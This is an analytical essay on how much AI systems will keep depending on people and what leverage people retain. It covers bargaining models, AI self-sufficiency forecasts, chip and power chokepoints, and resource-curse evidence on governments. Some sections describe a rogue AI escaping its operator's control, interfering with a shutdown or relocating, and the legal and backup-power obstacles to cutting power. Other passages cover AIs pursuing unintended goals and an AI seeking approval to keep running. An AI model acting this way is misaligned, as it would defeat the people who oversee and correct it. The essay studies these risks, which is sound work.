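Pay might not decline smoothly either. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that automation first raises wages and later lowers them, and that wages stay high only while labour is scarce relative to capital. According to Smith, wages in their model collapse suddenly, though not completely, when machines take over the last task that only people could do. If so, rising wages would be weak evidence that people's position was safe.

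### Competition, abundance and modest goals

Competing AI systems might bid against each other for people's help. In the model, this raises people's share, but never above 1 − θ, because no AI would give up more for people's cooperation than it gained from it. At θ = 0.9, people get at most 0.1, even with strong competition. Copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might not compete at all. People also compete with each other, and a group gains little from supplying something that AI could get as easily from others.

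A richer economy could support people with far fewer resources. If resources became ten times as productive in human hands, so that s rose from 5 to 50, people would need only 2% of the resources to reach their old standard of living. If κ also rose tenfold, from 10 to 100, the alignment required of an independent AI with all the bargaining power would stay at 0.84 instead of rising to 0.98. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever is left. Needing fewer resources helps people only if the AI cares about them somewhat, because an AI that doesn't care at all would still count giving up 2% as a loss.

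In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, mutual benefit would end but nobody would be worse off than before AI. The Decoder reports that LeCun expects something similar because nobody is designing AI to compete with people for the same resources.

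An AI could compete with people for resources without anyone designing it to, if it needed them for some other goal. Data centres already use land and electricity that people could use, although for now companies are the ones bidding for them. Whether an independent AI would leave people alone depends largely on how many resources its goals require. This makes satiable goals, which limited resources can fully meet, the most promising reply to the model. An AI that needed little would have less use for people's resources and would lose less by sharing its own. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable system's goals are satiable, and Mohseni lists this among the problems to solve while people still have leverage.

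### Subordination and law

If AI stays a tool, as LeCun expects, the second party in the model is the people who control it, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. A company whose AI did all its work would need employees no more than an independent AI would. LeCun is confident because people set the AI's goals, but this amounts to predicting that alignment will succeed, at least with whoever sets them. That prediction may be right, but Mohseni cites experiments in which AI systems acted on goals their developers did not intend.

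Hanson's proposal raises the question of who would enforce the law against an AI much stronger than the human citizens. In the model, courts and penalties raise γ, so they protect people only while the penalty is large compared with what the AI can achieve. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on that AI's alignment, and if something built into the first AI makes it obey, that is itself a kind of alignment. Legal rights for AI systems have a similar limit, since the right to trade gives an AI a reason to keep the peace only while trading with people is worth more to it than taking what they have.

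### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside much larger cells for more than a billion years. But the host cell controls them, because most of their genes have moved to its nucleus, and it still needs what they do. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do the essential work of its mitochondria and then lost them.

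Domesticated animals and crops are another case where the weaker partner survives on the stronger one's terms, because people control its reproduction. Mohseni points out that people would be the domesticated partner in a relationship with far more capable AI, which is not what those who hope for mutual need have in mind.

Horses show how quickly such a partnership can shrink. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and feeding them had become cheaper. But as Smith explains, they declined because they took up urban land and people's time, which had become more valuable in other uses.

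None of these cases is similar enough to that of people and AI to show what will happen. A host cell can't plan what to do with its mitochondria, and horses never owned land. People, by contrast, own nearly all the land and energy that AI would need, and they make the laws about who can use them. Smith thinks most governments would step in before they let people starve to keep data centres running.

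## What do AI systems still need from people, and can people withhold it?

People still supply nearly everything that AI runs on. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still cut that sector's output to zero. Combine harvesters have greatly increased what a farmer can grow, but they would stand idle with nobody to run them. The mines, factories and power plants behind AI would also stop without people, so in Mohseni's terms AI's independence from people is still close to zero.

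AI systems' need for people gives people leverage only if they can withhold what is needed and bear the consequences. For now, a company would bear the loss, either the AI supplier or the operator of its data centres. An AI system with its own aims would need the same physical inputs, but any account of how it would bargain over them rests on theoretical models.

### Skilled physical work

AI systems need people to repair and replace equipment in data centres. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in power demand are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out. Further up the supply chain, people mine quartz, run chip plants and maintain power lines. Nobody has counted all these people, but in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that today's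 AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

The specialists would be the hardest to replace. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, imagines every employee of the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks restarting the plants could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a given machine from causing a certain fault.

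Tens of millions of workers in many countries cannot easily act together, and most of them don't work only for AI. The crews who supply a data centre with electricity also supply the homes around it. A strike would hurt those households too, probably before it affected the data centre, since few homes have a backup generator. Technicians inside data centres could strike with less harm to outsiders, but they would still disrupt other services that run there. They would also lose their wages, and the less specialised might lose their jobs to replacements.

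### Advanced chips

Chips come closest to being a chokepoint. Several AI companies design their own, but Cotra describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck in making them, and TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments can also limit whom such companies sell to. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has relaxed some of the restrictions.

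A chip embargo would take effect slowly. Heatmap's *bring your own generation comes with its own risks* puts the lifetime of AI chips at one to three years, compared with 25 to 30 for power plants. If every chip lasted three years and their ages were evenly spread, an embargo would remove a third of the world's AI computing in the first year. The real loss would probably be smaller, because operators replace many chips when better ones come out and could keep the old ones running instead.

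Withholding new chips is a poor response to an emergency because existing AI services could continue for a while, but it can slow AI's growth with fairly little disruption. Chipmakers would lose sales, and the public would go without services that the new chips might have provided, but institutions would have time to prepare for losing the services they already use.

### Electricity

Cutting the power seems a much faster way to stop an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both quickly and legally cut the power to a system that had escaped the control of the company running it.

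The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. In a far worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The original developer can't switch that copy off because it controls neither the adapted system nor the hardware.

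Colgan and colleagues list six responses and put cutting the power last because it is the "least precise and costliest". The first two are monitoring the system and voluntarily disconnecting it from networks. The other four face institutional obstacles.

| Response | Who has to act | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the model | Developer | Some copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
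| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator may be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and hosting companies | Many private companies must comply, under legal powers that are untested or fit the case badly |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power can keep the site running |

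A capable system might also interfere with a shutdown or move elsewhere. According to the paper, cutting the power would then be unlikely to work.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the law was not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

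The federal government has emergency powers over electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. The department has generally used it to keep generators running. In 2026 it also began letting grid operators tell large power users, including data centres, to switch to their own backup generators during heat waves, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. That leaves more electricity for everyone else, but the computers stay on. Colgan and colleagues note that backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

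Texas lawmakers have gone further by ordering standards for when utilities must disconnect large users in a power emergency, according to Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy*. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce it or cut it off temporarily. Both measures are meant for shortages, so they might not authorise a shutdown if electricity were plentiful and the AI were the problem, but they would give utilities a procedure and some practice in using it. Federal regulators have been less willing to impose such duties. In October 2026 they rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages, Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.

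Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, want to make technology companies build an off switch into their AI systems, according to *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that opposes the bill. The switch could help if it still worked after another firm had adapted the model. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals pay too much attention to who should decide to stop a system and too little to how to carry out that decision.

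Some companies are reducing their need for the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt data centre that Amazon is developing in West Texas, powered by gas and not connected to the grid. Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts nearby. An opinion article in RTO Insider promotes such power systems partly as "freedom from political meddling". These sites would still need fuel and spare parts, which people could withhold, but the local utility would have no control over their power supply.

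Utilities could also come to depend on data centres. An opinion piece in Utility Dive imagines a utility that pays data centres to use less electricity during heat waves. This works so well that the utility signs more such contracts instead of spending $3 billion on transmission lines. By the fifth year it cannot meet peak demand without the data centres' cooperation. This hypothetical utility loses its fallback much as the utility that let its dispatchers retire did.

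Even if officials could cut the power instantly, they would have to consider who else relied on the site. If critical services come to rely on AI as much as Pendleton and colleagues expect, shutting down a data centre could stop services at a hospital or water company as well as the system that caused the alarm. Shutting down a site that rents space to many businesses would also cut off unrelated ones. The more services depend on a site, the longer officials are likely to hesitate, and the less its operator has to fear a threat to disconnect it. The threat is more believable when institutions can run their services elsewhere or by hand.

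### Legal permission

New data centres need permits, and local opposition has made these harder to get. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and West) discusses a rise in moratoriums, which temporarily stop construction. By August 2026 such opposition threatened $130 billion of investment, according to *Protests Against Data Centers Are Now Threatening $130 Billion* (Wilkins, 2026). Political support can also disappear quickly. Texas had wanted data centres for their economic benefits, but that same month its governor, Greg Abbott, said AI companies had "basically dug their own grave" (Tangermann, 2026, *Texas Governor Suddenly Turns on Data Centers as Backlash Grows*).

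A town can usually refuse a new data centre without much harm. It gives up some jobs and tax revenue but loses no service it already has. But the developer can often build in another town, and a ban on new sites doesn't affect existing ones. A national ban would leave fewer alternatives, although companies could still build abroad. Lee Zeldin, a Trump administration official, cited China when he warned against banning data centres, according to an article from The Hill excerpted in DebateUS's *Resolved*.

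A company that needs an official's approval has a reason to influence that official. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains so much influence that its regulator serves the industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because a regulator may rely on the industry for technical expertise, or its staff may hope to work there later. If AI suppliers became the main source of advice on whether AI was safe, regulators could keep the legal power to refuse permission but rarely use it against those suppliers.

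Companies can also try to reduce the number of officials whose approval they need. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026, arguing partly that it violated the First Amendment, Energy Central reports. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed exempting large power users from federal electricity regulation, according to RTO Insider. Lawsuits and bills are open, lawful ways to change rules, and a challenge may be right on the merits, so neither is evidence of capture, but if they succeed, fewer people can refuse approval.

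An AI system that had its own aims and needed human approval to keep running would have the same incentive. This is an inference from how companies and regulators behave, since none of these cases involves an AI system lobbying for itself.

### Customers' money

AI companies need money for workers, chips and electricity. Oracle, which is building data centres for AI, told investors that growing its cloud business would require "significant capital and operating expenditures". Its annual report also warned of construction delays, supply-chain problems, higher energy costs and new regulations, according to *Oracle's Data Center Warning Is a Worst-Case Scenario* (Gil, 2026).

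Investors and lenders can replace revenue from customers for a time. S&P Global has found that lenders are growing wary of rapidly rising borrowing and that the largest cloud companies are paying more to borrow relative to risk-free bonds, according to an extract in DebateUS's collection. Most lenders expect to be repaid eventually from customer revenue, so they are unlikely to fund AI for long if customers leave. A government could keep funding it if it wanted AI for military or political reasons.

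Customers could have a great deal of leverage if they acted together, but there are too many of them to do so easily. A person who uses a chatbot to draft emails can cancel easily, but one cancellation makes no difference to the supplier. A large utility's business matters much more, but the utility may be unable to leave if AI runs its grid. Governments have more leverage because they can restrict what other customers buy, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

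Money would stop mattering before physical inputs did. Companies use money to get people to do things, so if AI systems and robots did all the work, their owner would need far less of it. People could then charge only for what they still owned, such as land and energy, and only while someone enforced their ownership.

### How long AI will need people's work

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A highly capable AI in a data centre would not qualify if people still had to repair the power plant.

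Such a population would first have to maintain what it already had, using robots to repair buildings and power lines. To grow, it would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants. Eventually it would also have to find new materials when old sources ran out and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

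Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects companies to automate their physical and computer work at the same time, because anyone who could produce more chips would make a lot of money. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. She also thinks very capable AI might bypass ordinary robots by designing tiny machines that reproduce somewhat like bacteria.

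Lee puts the chance of AI self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His view comes partly from watching delivery robots and driverless cars spread much more slowly than he expected. Six years after he saw sidewalk robots that seemed ready for widespread use, they still weren't widespread, although he knew of no major breakthrough they needed.

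Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra leans towards software as the main obstacle, and it is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week is too expensive to use. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. Even that small share would require many people, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile and someone else has to climb a telephone pole.

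A 2026 estimate of the work involved uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It starts with today's economy, replaces human workers with chips and robots, and keeps only what is needed to make more chips and robots. Most services and consumer goods disappear, along with the need for waiters, doctors and lawyers. Most of what remains is construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry.

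In this smaller economy, more than half of the work becomes unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, and 8% is inspecting or measuring things. The remaining third requires moving around and handling objects. About half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair, often in awkward places.

The estimate suggests that human-level AI could probably automate almost all of this work, but that a few per cent would be out of reach if one tried to automate everything now. The hardest jobs include threading cables and working by feel inside cabinets. If a power plant eventually stops because no one does the remaining few per cent, AI is not self-sufficient, however much of the other work robots do.

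Current robots provide some evidence for each side. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household tasks that he thought were beyond existing robots, and within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Holson then set harder tasks, which robots had not completed when the estimate appeared. Humanoid robots can load a dishwasher or fold laundry, but in some of the best demonstrations a person controlled the robot remotely. Those demonstrations are good evidence that the robot's body can do the task, but little evidence about whether software could control it.

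The number of robots also matters. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and Cotra uses 10,000 a year as a rough figure for current production. Lee thinks replacing people might take 100 million to a billion robots. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, the total reaches 100 million after about 13 years, or about 24 years if production doubles every two years. Reaching that total in ten years would require production to grow about 2.6-fold every year. Cotra's forecast therefore seems to require that production grows very rapidly, that far fewer humanoids are needed, or that people can be replaced without them.

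### When AI directs the workers

AI may still need human workers well after it stops needing skilled ones. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages of industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human labour, perhaps by watching through a worker's phone and giving instructions. The note estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold in this stage, with better workers doubling it, better-run firms tripling it and people moving into manual jobs doubling it again.

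In the second stage, robots build more robots without human labour. The world's robot population last took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling in this stage might take about a year. One of their methods compares what US manufacturing produces in a year with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio implies a doubling time of about two years, but they shorten this estimate because AI would run factories better and around the clock. In the third stage, microscopic machines do the building. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling could eventually take days or weeks, as it does in some small animal populations.

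The paper calls these results rough, and the later figures depend on technology that does not exist. The first stage needs the least new technology, since people already have the bodies and phones it requires. It would also change workers' leverage. A chip plant that depends on a few thousand specialists can't easily replace them, but if AI could guide any careful person through the same repairs, the plant would need only someone willing to do them. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society's labour in this way a decade or more before robots could replace that labour, though he doubts that people would accept such direction.

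Cotra therefore wants to track how many people AI needs and how specialised they have to be. Once the number fell to thousands, a small group that was coerced or chose to cooperate could supply all the labour AI needed, even if everyone else refused.

### Why being needed may not pay

Mohseni proves that suppliers who can replace one another gain nothing from being needed. Suppose two mines produce the same mineral, which is worth 100 to an AI company, and either mine could supply all of it. Each mine could earn 10 by selling elsewhere. If the first mine asks for 60, the second can ask for 59 and get the contract. They undercut each other until the price is about 10, so the company keeps about 90 of the mineral's value even though it cannot do without the mineral.

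If the mines agreed to sell only together, the company would have no other supplier. Splitting the surplus of 90 equally would give the mines a price of 55. The company's need for the mineral is the same whether or not the mines sell together.

The result assumes that any one supplier could meet the whole demand. If the company needed everything both mines could produce, neither could take the other's business by charging less. This helps explain why scarce specialists can be well paid during a building boom even when they compete. Their advantage lasts until more people learn the job or AI can guide untrained people through it.

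The same reasoning applies to towns that compete for data centres and to workers whom AI can direct. By contrast, whoever controls the supply of advanced chips has few competitors. Proposals to govern AI through the computing power it needs would preserve some human leverage, but only the chipmakers and governments that controlled the chip supply would hold it.

Mohseni illustrates the consequences with an AI that bargains with two groups of people. One group, 5% of the population, controls an input that the AI needs. This group stays above its pre-AI baseline even if the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to people's welfare, is zero and its independence is as high as 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone else reaches their baseline only if alignment is at least 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and at least 0.96 when independence is 0.9.

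Satisfying the small group also takes fewer resources. In the example, restoring its members to their baseline takes 0.5% of all resources, plus the 5% they use up in supplying the input. Restoring everyone else takes 9.5%. People could therefore be better off on average than before AI even though most were worse off.

Control of the input explains only part of the gap. Mohseni also assumes that everyone else has less than half the small group's bargaining power and would lose 80% of their baseline in a conflict, compared with 20% for the small group. When he gives everyone the small group's values for both, the rest of the population needs no alignment from the AI at an independence of 0.5. So people who control no chokepoint could do much better if they had enough to live on during a dispute, or could bargain as a group. They might also get a share from the people who do control one, but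 only if they had some leverage over those people.

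## Do governments and firms serve people because they need them?

Most people don't control a chokepoint, yet governments build schools for them and companies compete to hire them. One explanation is that institutions need ordinary people in large numbers. A government can easily lose one taxpayer, but it could not run without taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI took over their work, governments and firms might have less reason to serve them.

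*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument at length. The argument mainly concerns institutions and the people who live under them, and it would apply even if AI systems had no aims of their own and only did what their owners asked.

### How replacing people could weaken their influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep economies, states and cultures working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is simply taking part, because none of these systems has been able to run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

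In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would sell more to whoever had money, such as AI's owners and other companies. A strike would also achieve little at a company that could run without the strikers.

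States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and use force. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. A government using automated weapons would not face such refusals, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat much of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. They acknowledge that Sydney did little harm.

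These changes could reinforce each other. Suppose wages fall and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. In Emerson's terms, power would shift from citizens to the state. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax. Nobody would have to plan any of this, because each firm that replaced its staff would save money, and each army that automated would gain an advantage over rivals that did not.

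People might end up comfortable but with little say, or unable to afford necessities. The second outcome requires further assumptions, mainly that AI systems or their owners would outbid people for land and energy, as in Mohseni's model of people's share.

Institutions have also treated people terribly while needing them. Cotton planters in the American South relied on enslaved workers for nearly everything. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, real wages stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses this period as a warning about AI. People gained leverage from being needed only when they could refuse to work, and the law often stopped them from refusing. But the freedom to refuse would give them much less leverage if nobody needed their work.

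### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful institutions, including governments and companies, look after people because people bring in money or can threaten the institutions' hold on power. Technology companies in Silicon Valley have offered free meals and laundry because they needed scarce engineers, who could easily leave for a competitor. Governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax.

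Drago and Laine compare a country that lives on AI revenue with a rentier state, one that gets much of its income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people. Such a government has less financial reason to educate its citizens. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies provided a share similar to oil's in those two countries, the intelligence curse would be taking hold.

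Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human officials and guards. But the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies now earn much of their money from people and businesses that need incomes to pay for AI. AI companies also compete with each other, whereas a government can own all the oil under its territory.

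A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *The Intelligence Curse* assumes AI progress stops after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. If AI systems became powerful enough to ignore governments, the incentives of human rulers would matter much less.

### Does oil make governments less accountable?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first broad statistical test, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He tested whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a government's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He controlled for income, religion, the previous score and membership of a group of mostly rich countries.

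Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A country as reliant on them as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them instead of the state.

Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that Ross did not measure. When he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, a result he reported in a footnote.

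Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on this problem. They collected data going back to 1800 and used methods that control for fixed differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history. They also examined, one at a time, 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As their resource wealth grew, eight became less democratic, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

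*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. The table shows a country's chance of becoming democratic in any one year, by oil production per person.

| Period | Less than $100 of oil | More than $100 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Oil made little difference to democracy before 1980. Afterwards, democracy spread through much of the world, but not to most oil producers. Andersen and Ross argue that Haber and Menaldo overlooked this because they compared each oil country with its own past. Many oil countries had become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil had changed much more.

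They attribute the shift to the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If this explanation is right, oil protected rulers from democracy only once they controlled the money from it. AI's effect on governments would then also depend on who collects the profits.

Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove this explanation, and their estimates depend on the year they choose for the break. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. Ross had tested for a similar problem in 2001 by allowing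 for whatever was distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula. The estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60% but did not disappear.

A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil hinders democracy. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) still reports no consensus that the curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

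Ross reports an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that tested the proposed mechanism more directly by comparing the effects of taxation and windfall revenue. Taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, but a windfall did not. This suggests that people watch public money more carefully when they think of it as theirs.

### Norway and other democracies with oil

Norway has plenty of oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It saved much of the revenue in a public fund, worth over $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil.

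Norway is good evidence that a government can receive a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens without neglecting them. However, about 70% of its revenue comes from other sources, mostly from people who work and spend, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a government hardly needed its citizens' money.

Other countries have combined resource wealth with democracy. Smith and Waldner mention the United States and Canada, which grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and Venezuela, where oil arguably paid for decades of democracy. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, Guyana's recent oil boom has not fundamentally changed its politics either. Ross reviewed the research and found conflicting results on whether oil weakens existing democracies, strengthens them or does neither.

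Local studies are less reassuring. In Brazil, a 10% increase in federal money for a town was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption auditors found. The extra money also helped mayors win re-election against less educated opponents. Voters in these towns still had elections but had less control over the people they elected.

The evidence from oil therefore supports a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. Authoritarian governments with oil income tend to last longer, but researchers have not shown that well-established democracies with oil income usually become less democratic.

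Authoritarian oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar oil income per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on their people when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan fought a rebellion in the south of the country in the 1970s.

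### Did revolts and mass armies win people the vote?

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered higher spending instead, but people would have expected them to withdraw it once the unrest had passed, and the vote was harder to take back.

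Several studies link unrest to the extension of the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) studied the riots by English farm workers that preceded the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote. Places closer to the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries, with some evidence that war had the same effect.

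Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argued that Britain's elite had reason to extend the vote even without a threat. In their account, many members of the elite were tired of politicians who bought small groups of voters with favours. A larger electorate would make that too expensive and push politicians towards services that benefited everyone, such as clean water, which growing cities badly needed.

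In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman reviewed every transition to democracy since 1800. He concluded that theories in which rulers deliberately share power, whether to avoid revolution or to motivate soldiers, could explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it through mistakes, such as calling an election they wrongly expected to win. If Treisman is right, people's usefulness rarely persuaded rulers to give up power. It could still have mattered after a ruler's mistake, because he then needed soldiers and officials to obey him if he was to stay in power.

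Countries that relied on mass armies have a mixed record on voting rights too. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after millions had fought or worked for the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted men for a century, yet until 1918 it kept a voting system that gave the biggest taxpayers the most weight. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until 1965. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

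The link between mass armies and taxes on the rich is stronger. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that mass mobilisation for war led to high taxes on the rich, but wider voting rights alone did not. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

Scheve and Stasavage think this happened because of fairness. Governments were conscripting ordinary families' sons, so people demanded that the rich contribute through higher taxes. Other explanations are hard to rule out, since a government at war also needs money and the rich have most of it. The effects of war are also hard to separate from those of revolution. The Russian Revolution came during the First World War, and Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen argue in *Reforming to Survive* (2022) that fear of its spread led elites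 elsewhere to accept new social policies.

If governments have acted mainly out of fairness, people might win high taxes on AI companies even without leverage. They could argue, for example, that these companies profited from public subsidies or from training AI on everyone's writing. That argument would probably achieve less if governments have acted because they needed soldiers or feared revolt.

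### Could people keep their influence anyway?

People would still have votes, property and legal rights if nobody needed their work. Few pensioners work and none serve as soldiers, for example, but politicians court them because they vote, and many own homes and shares. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people can keep their rights but lose control over decisions, for instance if AI systems draft laws too complex for legislators to follow. Most workers also have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to retire, and a whole population without work would lack this support.

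One could test this reply by watching the groups whose work AI replaces first. Evidence that they kept voting and governments protected their incomes would support the reply. It would look much weaker if their benefits shrank despite their votes, or if courts stopped enforcing their rights against AI companies.

Institutions can also outlast the conditions that created them. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote. Taxes on the rich were less durable, and the top American rate fell from 91% in the early 1960s to 28% in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage attribute such falls partly to precision weapons, which made mass armies less useful and so weakened the fairness argument for taxing the rich. Many other things changed over those decades, but this pattern fits the disempowerment argument fairly well, since people kept the formal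 right to vote but lost some of what had come with it.

Both countries still needed workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing conscripts. Better evidence would come from a democracy that, for a generation or more, got most of its revenue from AI and still changed its policies when voters wanted. Evidence on the other side would be a country where elections continued as usual but policy increasingly followed the wishes of AI companies.

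AI may also make citizens more powerful. It could help a tenant challenge an eviction, a journalist search thousands of public contracts, or a small town understand a bill before the vote. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* accepts the comparison with oil but concludes that the solution is to make AI available to everyone, so that a few owners cannot monopolise the benefits.

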